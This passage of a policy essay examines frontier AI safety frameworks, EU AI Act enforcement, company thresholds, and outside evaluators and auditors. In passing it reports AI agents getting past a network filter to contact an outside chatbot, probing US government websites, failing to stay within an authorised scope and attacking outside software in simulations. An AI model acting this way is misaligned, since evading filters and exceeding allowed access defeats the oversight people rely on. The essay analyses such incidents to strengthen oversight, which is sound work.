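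Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the research group behind the nine cyberattack models, is quoted in the article as expecting the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027.

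A good use of it would be to ask several developers for their scenarios about the same risk, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, and compare them. The Office could then publish what a good scenario contains, which would fix much of what is wrong with Measure 2.2 without a change in the law. But the Office may not have enough staff to do this. The chairs who oversaw the safety chapter wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier AI development and work out what it means for the Office.

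### What companies promise

Companies publish their own if-then commitments in safety frameworks. The 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria, taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice in the AI industry on every criterion would score 54%.

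Meta scored highest on risk modelling, at 41%, because it published threat scenarios. xAI came second, at 31%, because it described the steps towards a biological weapon. The other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. No company published the probability or severity of the risks it modelled.

The companies described who makes decisions better than what would trigger them. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for their procedures for approving or stopping a model. But eight scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI gave one of the few numbers. Its threshold for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. None of the 12 gave a proper numerical standard for safeguards, such as a maximum share of attempts that may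 get past them.

These scores measure only what companies publish, and a company can have better procedures than it publishes, or publish good ones and ignore them. The scoring also involves judgement, and the researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Still, outsiders can't hold a company to a threshold they can't find in its published framework.

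METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a more definite version could look like. Its cyberattack tier covers models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a company must protect its weights against theft by most attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for misuse and train the model to refuse harmful requests. METR warns that these measures may not be enough and that benchmark scores don't translate clearly into real harm.

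The template's biology tier shows how a definite rule can still leave room for argument. The tier covers models that would significantly help non-experts cause more than 100 deaths with a chemical or biological weapon. METR presumes that a model is in this tier if it does as well on biology benchmarks as certain models from 2025, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicates otherwise. The 2025 novice trial is such evidence, but it was small, so companies could disagree about whether its null result is enough to take a model out of the tier. To prevent this, the rule would have to state beforehand how large a trial must be and how large a benefit it must rule out.

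### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI's framework had a "Critical" tier for cyber capability long before GPT-6 Astra. Stelling and colleagues found that the company had committed to "halt further development" at Critical thresholds. They also found that it had described in detail the security it would require for the tier below, "High", but not for Critical.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

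A question stated beforehand clearly played a part here. OpenAI had to ask whether Astra was Critical, and the answer came with restrictions on who could use it for hacking. But someone who had read only "halt further development" would hardly have predicted a release two days after the announcement. The release could be consistent with that commitment if OpenAI had put adequate safeguards in place by then. However, the framework left much of the response to a Critical model open. It didn't specify what safeguards would be adequate, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether OpenAI had them.

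In August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India traced the second pause to an agent that got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government websites. In both accounts OpenAI was reacting to incidents, and neither mentions a threshold set in advance. The company said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that outsiders can't check.

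The clearest case of a test result changing a decision is GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was an expensive decision, and it suggests that safety tests can influence a release. But OpenAI hasn't published a threshold for "reliably", and it had released the original Astra despite that model's attacks on outside software projects in simulations. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra did worse or the company had become more cautious after the summer.

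### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had pledged to pause development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 in the third version of its framework. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic changed the commitment itself instead of acting on it, so it did not base this decision on a stated question. The new condition is also harder to check, since people can disagree about who is ahead and by how much. Anthropic could make it testable by naming the benchmarks it will use to decide who leads and the number of months that count as a significant lead.

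The change was smaller than it looks in one respect, because the previous version already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic also published a long explanation of the new version, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with changes at xAI and Google DeepMind that came without a clear justification.

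### Fixed and movable thresholds

Critics of company frameworks argue that developers write their own thresholds, judge for themselves whether they have reached them and can move them when competition gets tough. Revisions by two companies are good evidence for this. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 omitted them. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind replaced an example of AI research running at twice its 2020–2024 pace with the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

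Several frameworks also tie a company's standards to those of its rivals. If each company may match the weakest safeguards in the industry, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them without anyone breaking a promise.

Defenders of flexibility worry that a threshold set too early will bind developers to a bad measure. If a developer had promised in 2024 to stop once a model beat most expert virologists on the virology test, for example, it would have had to stop when OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025. Stopping then might have been wise, but the promise would have relied on a test that, as the novice trial showed, is a poor guide to what novices can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also objects that fixed thresholds put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on with weaker safeguards.

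The worry about bad measures justifies letting developers replace thresholds, but not after they see the result. A developer could publish every change with its reasons, apply stricter thresholds at once, and apply looser ones only to models it hasn't yet tested. If the old threshold was badly chosen, the developer loses some time on one launch.

This rule doesn't remove the pressure from competitors. A common legal standard would help more, but the EU's code provides only part of one, because each developer defines its own tiers. Two companies could test equally capable models, put them in different tiers, and still both comply with the code.

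### Evaluators and auditors

The most common remedy for self-assessment is to bring in outside evaluators, who test the model, and outside auditors, who check whether the company followed its rules. In the chain for model M, an evaluator would count the attacks, and an auditor would confirm that the developer set the thresholds before the runs and gave M the access that the result allowed.

An audit alone can miss the main problem. Anthropic's earlier framework provided for an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor with that task could confirm that the right people had met and signed the right report, even if their threshold was far too high. Evaluation alone isn't enough either, because a company can still release a model that an evaluator has found to be dangerous.

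Both also need to be free to report what they find. None of the 12 frameworks contained a promise not to interfere with outside findings. The EU's code goes further by requiring developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers also can't normally block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. They are supposed to use outside evaluators before a release too, but METR's template allows exceptions if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified.

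An evaluator can't easily be independent when the developer pays it and decides how much access it gets. Outsiders also make mistakes, as Irregular did when its test environments turned out to be connected to the internet. As an inexpensive safeguard, developers could deposit their thresholds and planned actions with the AI Office before testing begins. The thresholds could stay confidential until launch, so rivals wouldn't learn them early, and an auditor could compare them with what the company did.

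Evaluators also need more time than the three days Apollo Research had with Astra. If M's 7,500 runs take four weeks and must finish by 19 February, the evaluator needs access by 22 January. The developer should add that date to the chain and treat the test as unfinished if access comes late.
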